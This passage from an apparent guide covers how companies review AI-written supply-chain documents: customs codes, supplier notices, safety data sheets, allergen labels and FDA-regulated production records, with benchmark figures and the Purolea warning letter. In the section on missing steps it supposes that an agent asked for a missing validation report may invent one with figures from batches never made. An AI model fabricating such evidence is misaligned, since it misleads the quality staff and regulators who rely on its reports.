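The opposing position is that customers should decide which content works. The course notebook *Catalog AI* summarises a Harvard Business Review article about Amazon, where most AI-written changes to product pages were unreliable at first and few improved sales. Amazon responded with automated guardrails and experiments on shoppers rather than human review, and used the results to guide the next round of writing. This avoids arguments between editors and can show when a headline that staff liked doesn't sell.

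But experiments need a lot of visitors. If 2 percent of a page's visitors buy the jacket, reliably detecting a rise to 2.2 percent takes about 80,000 visitors for each version. The retailer could test a writing prompt across thousands of pages, but the page for one pair of gloves would get too few visitors to test its description. Using a model to predict what shoppers would do, instead of running the experiment, is still unproven. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) presents a system that either predicts the winner of such an experiment or gives no answer. Its developers call the predictions exploratory and keep them off by default.

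Choosing text by sales also favors exaggeration, since "completely waterproof" may well sell more jackets than "keeps out light rain". And a rise in sales this month doesn't show whether customers will think less of the brand next year. A company can therefore use experiments to choose between texts that have already passed the checks for truth, but not to replace those checks.

The people who care about the retailer's voice will have most influence at the start, by approving examples for each channel and setting limits on humour and urgency. An LLM judge can then remove the dullest drafts, much as Amazon uses a second model to flag product descriptions that are too generic. A slightly flat caption does too little harm to justify having a person review every item. But a badly judged joke in a message about a death or a natural disaster could do lasting damage to the brand, so a content rule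 should send every text on such subjects to a person.

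## Applying the method to supply-chain documents

Errors in supply-chain documents can have more serious consequences than a clumsy sentence on a product page, which a shopper reads past. If a supplier's ordering software receives the wrong quantity, for example, the supplier starts making that quantity. The table below applies the decision to six kinds of supply-chain document. The jacket manufacturer's pipeline produces the first three, plus safety data sheets for a waterproofing spray that the company sells in the EU. The labels are from the maker of the oat bar, and the last row is for a US medicine manufacturer.

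| Document | Harm | Legal duty | Usable automated checks | Level of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery-status messages | Low; medium if a factory plans its work by them | The contract with the recipient | Comparison of order number, date and quantity with the carrier's data | Automated checks and a small random sample |
| Supplier notices | Medium | The contract, and limits on who may commit the company | Match with the order; fixed rule for changed figures | A person approves any change to an order, price, specification or deadline; a sample of the rest |
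| Customs codes | Medium | In the US, reasonable care by the importer | Lookup in the current tariff and in a list of approved codes | A specialist reviews the code for every new or changed product |
| Allergen and ingredient labels | High | Mandatory declarations; liability if false | Comparison of the recipe with the legal list of allergens | A person reviews every new or changed label |
| Safety data sheets | High | In the EU, a competent person must prepare them | Fixed rules for required sections and units | A competent person reviews every sheet and revision |
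| Production records for medicines | High | In the US, the quality unit must approve procedures and review batch records | Totals, limits, dates, and a list of required steps | The quality unit reviews every record |

Customs codes rate only medium because a wrong one usually causes a delay or a financial loss that the company can recover from. A specialist still reviews each new code because language models get so many of them wrong.

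### Why one field can outweigh a page of prose

Suppose an agent writes a supplier notice that orders 12,000 metres of fabric instead of 1,200. The covering text describes "a small repeat order", but the supplier's software processes only the number. At $4.50 a metre, the order comes to $54,000 instead of $5,400. Recipients usually ask about a confusing paragraph, but nobody asks about a wrong number because it looks just like a correct one.

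An LLM judge that scores a whole notice for clarity and completeness could give it nearly full marks even if a field is wrong. High per-field accuracy can also be misleading. If a document has 40 fields and the pipeline gets each one right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, about a third of the documents contain at least one wrong field. The company should therefore list the fields that people act on, such as quantities, dates, units and codes, and measure the miss rate for each.

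The same field can also matter more to one recipient than to another. A wrong arrival date annoys a shop that can look up the parcel, but a factory that has booked a sewing line for that date may lose a day's work. The manufacturer can send routine status messages after automated checks alone and have a person review any message that changes a date the factory relies on.

### How well language models choose customs codes

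Every imported product needs a code, which determines the duty and often the permits required. The first six digits come from the Harmonized System, an international classification, and countries add their own digits. US imports need ten digits in total. According to Thomson Reuters, which sells tariff software, US customs in June 2026 indefinitely suspended the exemption for shipments worth up to $800, so these shipments now need all ten digits too.

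The difficulty is in applying rules that conflict. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang et al., 2026) gives the example of plastic filament for 3D printers. The filament's material points to one code, but its form, a thread more than a millimetre thick, points to another. The tariff's notes give priority to the form, but the paper's own system chose the code for the material.

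Lan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HSCODECOMP*, tested models and agents on 632 products from online shops, with codes assigned by 26 experts. Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025), in *ATLAS*, who work for a tariff-software company, used 200 US customs rulings and trained a model of their own on about 18,000 others. Applied to 1,000 shipments of one product each, the results look like this:

| System | Correct to six digits | Correct to ten digits | Wrong ten-digit codes in 1,000 shipments |
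|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues: best agent (GPT-5 with search tools and product images) | 62.4% | 46.8% | 532 |
| Lan and colleagues: GPT-5 with images but no tools | 60.0% | 29.3% | 707 |
| Yuvraj and Devarakonda: specially trained model | 57.5% | 40.0% | 600 |
| Yuvraj and Devarakonda: GPT-5-Thinking | 55.5% | 25.0% | 750 |
| Lan and colleagues: human experts | not given | 95.0% | 50 |

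At six digits, the best agent would get about 376 of the 1,000 wrong. If a shipment contains five different products and the errors are independent, the agent would get all five ten-digit codes right only about 2 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the experts. Not every wrong code costs money, though, because neighbouring codes can carry the same duty.

These figures probably understate what a manufacturer could achieve now, because the models date from 2025 and the tests over-represent difficult products. Lan and colleagues removed near-duplicates so that easy, common items would not dominate, and customs rulings mostly cover products whose codes somebody had asked about.

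Some of the expert labels may be wrong as well. Zhang and colleagues built a system that follows six fixed steps, working down the tariff level by level and quoting the notes it relies on. With a 2026 model, its six-digit codes matched the labels for 64.2 percent of the 632 products. In an audit of the 226 disagreements, a language model gave a first opinion and a customs-trained expert made the decision. The expert found the system's code better supported in 96 cases and the label in 34. In 83 cases professionals could reasonably disagree, and in 13 the description or label was defective. In one of the 96 cases, the label put a pair of clear PVC rain boots under other plastic footwear, although the tariff has a heading for waterproof footwear.

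Zhang and colleagues count the 96 and the 13 in the system's favour and report a corrected accuracy of about 85.8 percent. However, their own counts give 515 of 632, or 81.5 percent, which would mean about 185 wrong codes in 1,000 shipments. The audit could only raise the score, because nobody looked for shared mistakes among the 406 products where the system and the label agreed. Its results are also hard to reconcile with a check by Lan and colleagues, in which another expert relabelled a tenth of the products and disagreed with only 2 percent of the codes. Experts who follow the same conventions may repeat the same mistakes, so neither figure is conclusive.

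Much higher scores need a close look. In *How We Measured 96.5% 10-digit HTS Accuracy*, Harmonize.ai, which sells a classification tool, claims 96.5 percent accuracy at ten digits on Yuvraj and Devarakonda's 200 rulings. The tool searches an index of 73,962 US customs rulings, and Harmonize.ai does not say whether it removed the test rulings from that index. If not, the tool could have looked up the answers. Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) warn in *HSCodeComp*, an earlier version of the online-shop test, that tests built from public rulings suffer from this kind of leakage. A buyer should test such a tool on its own products, using unpublished codes that its specialists have settled.

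Better instructions may not help much either. When Yang and colleagues gave their best agent the decision rules that experts use, its ten-digit accuracy fell from 46.8 to 43.8 percent.

A fixed rule can at least reject tariff codes that don't exist. In *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) tested small language models that a port could run on its own computers. Without special training, the best model got 31.45 percent of six-digit codes right, and the models often produced numbers missing from the tariff or text that wasn't a six-digit number. To prevent this, the researchers let the model choose only digits that continue an existing code. Even a simple lookup would reject most random errors, because the tariff has only 5,612 six-digit codes, or about one in 178 of the possible six-digit numbers.

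A nonexistent code is a sign that the model could not classify the product. If software restricts the model to existing codes, that sign is lost, and the model may give a plausible wrong code instead. The manufacturer should first let the model answer without this restriction, then look up the code and send the product to a specialist if the code does not exist.

### Who answers for a wrong code

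US law requires importers to use reasonable care in classifying and valuing their goods. Of the three kinds of legal rule, this is a liability rule. Customs brokers, who file entries on importers' behalf, must exercise due diligence and responsible supervision over the work, and neither they nor the importers can delegate these duties to a model.

The maximum penalty for negligence that leaves duty unpaid is twice the unpaid amount or the value of the goods, whichever is lower. Suppose the manufacturer imports $50,000 of fabric under a code with a 10 percent duty when the right code carries 14 percent. It owes another $2,000 and could face a penalty of up to $4,000. A clerical error is not a violation unless it is part of a pattern of negligence, and a computer's unintended repetition of one such error does not by itself make a pattern. An importer who files whatever code a model produces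 should not count on that exception, because classifying a product is a judgement rather than clerical work.

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has also limited who may supply the codes. *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI* (Finn, 2026) describes ruling HQ H350722 of 16 January 2026. CBP found that a foreign company without a broker's licence was conducting "customs business", which importers may buy only from licensed brokers. The company had filed importers' registration forms and run a tool that extracted data from documents, and its AI classification tool could influence what went into an entry.

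According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, CBP accepts such a tool if it suggests codes of no more than six digits, as general information not tied to a particular import. However accurate the tool is, the unlicensed company may not give eight- or ten-digit codes to customers who have hired a broker through its platform, because it would then be directing how the entry is prepared. The manufacturer needs no licence to classify its own imports, but if it buys codes from an outside service, it should ask whether a licensed broker is responsible for them.

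### Approving a code once

Under the cost rule, reviewing new codes easily pays for itself. Suppose a specialist charges $60 per product and corrects 80 percent of the wrong codes. With 532 of every 1,000 codes wrong, review is worthwhile if each wrong code costs more than about $141.

But the review may use up most of the labour that automation saves. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argues in *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* that checking a classification takes as much effort as making one, so automation saves no labour if a human reviews the output. IAPS was considering export-control codes, for which it accepts no errors, and it tried only a few example questions on one model. The argument still seems right for a tariff code that nobody has settled before, since the specialist has to work through the same notes whether checking the code or choosing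 it.

The saving comes from reusing approved codes. If the manufacturer's 1,000 shipments contain 40 different products, a specialist can approve 40 codes and software can look them up for each shipment. A mistake in the list affects 25 shipments on average, so the manufacturer should have a second specialist classify the products it imports most, or ask CBP for a binding ruling. It also has to review the list when a product or the tariff changes. Duty rates need a separate, continuous lookup because, as Thomson Reuters points out, they can change at any time while the code stays the same.

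Like other reviewers, the specialist should decide before seeing the model's suggestions. Zhang and colleagues' system offers three codes, but for 21.7 percent of products the labeled six-digit code was not among them. Some of those labels may be wrong, but when the right code is missing, a specialist who only picks from the list will choose a wrong one.

### The Purolea case

In customs work, somebody at least knows a code is required. A company can also miss a requirement because its AI agents never mention it, as happened at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan maker of homeopathic medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected its plant from 28 to 30 October 2025 and sent it a warning letter on 2 April 2026 (FDA, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026).

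Purolea told the inspectors that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had created medicine specifications, procedures, and master production or control records (the standing instructions for making and checking a product). FDA objected to Purolea's failure to review these documents for accuracy and compliance with manufacturing rules, not to the drafting. It cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a company's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect a medicine's quality.

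The inspectors also found that Purolea had sold medicines without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces products that meet the specification. FDA requires it under 21 CFR 211.100. When the inspectors pointed this out, Purolea said it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent "never told" it.

If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for such work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an agent, however well an automated checker performs. An attorney interviewed by Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* said FDA's warning letter does not mean the agency is against AI. It was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential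 misuse of AI* (2026).

Most of the letter describes violations that FDA does not blame on AI. The inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves in the plant, and a loading door that opened production to the outside air. Purolea released medicines without testing them for microorganisms, did not adequately test its ingredients, and had a quality unit that did not make sure anyone reviewed batch records before release. It also sold products for shingles and genital herpes that FDA had not approved. All of this would have broken the rules even if people had written every document, so the case is little evidence of how often AI-written production records are wrong. Purolea was responsible for knowing the law, so the agent's failure to mention the validation requirement does not excuse the missing validation.

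### Finding a step that is missing

Suppose a diligent reviewer had checked every sentence in Purolea's procedures. The reviewer might have corrected a temperature or a test limit, but no sentence about process validation would have been there to correct. An LLM judge given the same procedures would have had the same problem. To find the gap, a checker has to begin with a list of what the law requires and look for evidence of each item. Part of such a list can come straight from the regulations in the letter:

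| Required step | Regulation | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Validate the process before selling the medicine | 21 CFR 211.100 | Measurements from trial batches |
| Have the quality unit approve procedures and specifications | 21 CFR 211.22(c) | A named approval of the exact version in use |
| Review batch records before release | 21 CFR 211.22(a) | A dated review for each batch |
| Test the identity of each ingredient | 21 CFR 211.84(d)(1) | A laboratory result for each delivery |
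| Test for harmful microorganisms where necessary | 21 CFR 211.165(b) | A laboratory result for each batch |

The list has to be independent of the pipeline. If the agent that wrote the procedures also writes the list, it can leave process validation out of both, and comparing them won't reveal the omission. A person who knows the regulations should write the list and decide which items apply to each product. Past enforcement actions help test whether the list is complete. FDA (2026) cited another manufacturer, Island Kinetics, for missing process validation, so a list without that item would be suspect.

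The evidence has to come from outside the pipeline too. If an agent is asked for a missing validation report, it may well write one, with convincing figures for trial batches that nobody made. A rule that only checks for a file called "validation report" would accept it. The checker should trace the figures to the instrument or laboratory that produced them, and a person from the quality unit should confirm that the work took place.

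Once the list exists, software can apply it consistently to every batch. The company can test this by deleting one required step from a copy of a production record and seeing whether anything stops the batch.

### Safety data sheets and allergen labels

A safety data sheet explains how to handle a hazardous chemical and what to do after a spill or an injury. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, a competent person must prepare the sheet and take account of what its users need and already know. The supplier must ensure that this person has had appropriate training, including refresher courses. REACH does not require a particular diploma or licence, so the jacket manufacturer should record why the person who wrote the data sheet for its spray is qualified to judge the solvents and the risk of inhaling them.

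Companies already use software to assemble safety data sheets, and REACH does not specify how much of the draft a language model may write. On a cautious reading, the competent person must control the content and be able to defend it, so a signature from an untrained manager would not be enough.

The EU format for safety data sheets has 16 fixed sections, an independent list that a rule can use to find gaps such as an empty section on protective equipment. The competent person must still judge whether "no gloves needed" is right for this spray. A rule is also good at catching an exposure limit in grams per cubic metre where the source has milligrams, an error by a factor of 1,000 that is easy to overlook in a long table.

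When new hazard information appears, the supplier must update the sheet without delay and send it to everyone who received the product in the previous 12 months. The pipeline therefore needs to store who received the spray and which version of the sheet they got.

Food law also lists the kinds of allergen that companies must declare, 14 in the EU and nine in the United States, so software can compare each ingredient in the oat bar's recipe with the list and block a label that omits an allergen. The check depends on a table that connects ingredients with allergens, such as whey with milk. The check would miss the almonds handled in the same factory, because they are not in the recipe. A person still has to compare each new label with the supplier's full allergen statement, and any change to the recipe should cancel the approval.

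### Where software does better than people

Automated rules should handle arithmetic and exact comparisons so that reviewers don't have to. Suppose a manufacturer orders 1,200 metres of fabric at $4.50 a metre, and the supplier's invoice is for 1,200 yards at $4.50 a yard. A busy reviewer sees 1,200, $4.50 and $5,400 on both documents and approves the payment. A rule that converts the units flags the invoice, because 1,200 yards is only about 1,097 metres, almost 9 percent less fabric than ordered. A rule also checks every line of a 40-line invoice in the same way, while a reviewer may become less attentive after a long run of correct invoices.

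Software is well suited to checking code formats. The last digit of a product's barcode number is calculated from the others, so a program can detect any single mistyped digit. Customs codes have no such digit, so one wrong keystroke can turn a valid code into another valid code. To catch that error, the program has to compare the code with the approved list for that product.

To match an order with an invoice, software compares the product, quantity, unit, price and currency, and ideally also the warehouse's record of what arrived. Companies usually allow a small difference so that rounding doesn't stop every payment. They need to limit the total difference across all invoices as well as the difference on each one. If the allowance is 2 percent per invoice and a supplier overcharges by 1.9 percent on 1,000 invoices of $5,400, every invoice passes and the buyer loses about $103,000.

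When an agent reads a scanned invoice, the matching rule compares the order with the agent's reading, not with the invoice itself, so a misreading can make the result wrong. If the agent can see the order, it may use the order to fill in a blurred quantity and create a false match. The agent should therefore read the invoice without access to the order, and a person should read any figure the agent can't make out.

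### When matching records are both wrong

Even a match shows only that the records agree. Suppose the manufacturer's product file lists 60 metres of fabric per roll, but the supplier now ships rolls of 50. An order for 20 rolls goes out as 1,200 metres, and the supplier's software copies that figure into the shipping notice and the invoice. When a warehouse worker scans the pallet, the receiving record takes its quantity from the shipping notice. All the documents show 1,200 metres and the automated check correctly reports a match, but the manufacturer has received only 1,000 metres and paid $900 too much.

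The documents all take the figure from the product file, so comparing more of them wouldn't reveal the mistake. Checks that rely on the same source miss the same errors. Measuring one roll would reveal it, and the warehouse can measure a few randomly chosen rolls each week. This is likely to catch the error quickly, because it affects every roll of that fabric.

Purolea took the same risk with its ingredients. It relied on its suppliers' certificates of analysis, which report the results of laboratory tests, without establishing that those tests were reliable. A production record copied from a certificate would match it exactly even if the ingredient were contaminated. FDA faulted Purolea for not establishing the tests' reliability, but does not say that any certificate was wrong.

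The regulation that Purolea broke, 21 CFR 211.84(d)(2), allows a manufacturer to use a supplier's results instead of repeating every test, but only if it tests the ingredient's identity itself and verifies the supplier's results at suitable intervals. The jacket manufacturer could likewise accept the fabric supplier's data sheet for routine deliveries, confirm on arrival that the fabric is the one it ordered, and send a sample to an independent laboratory a few times a year.
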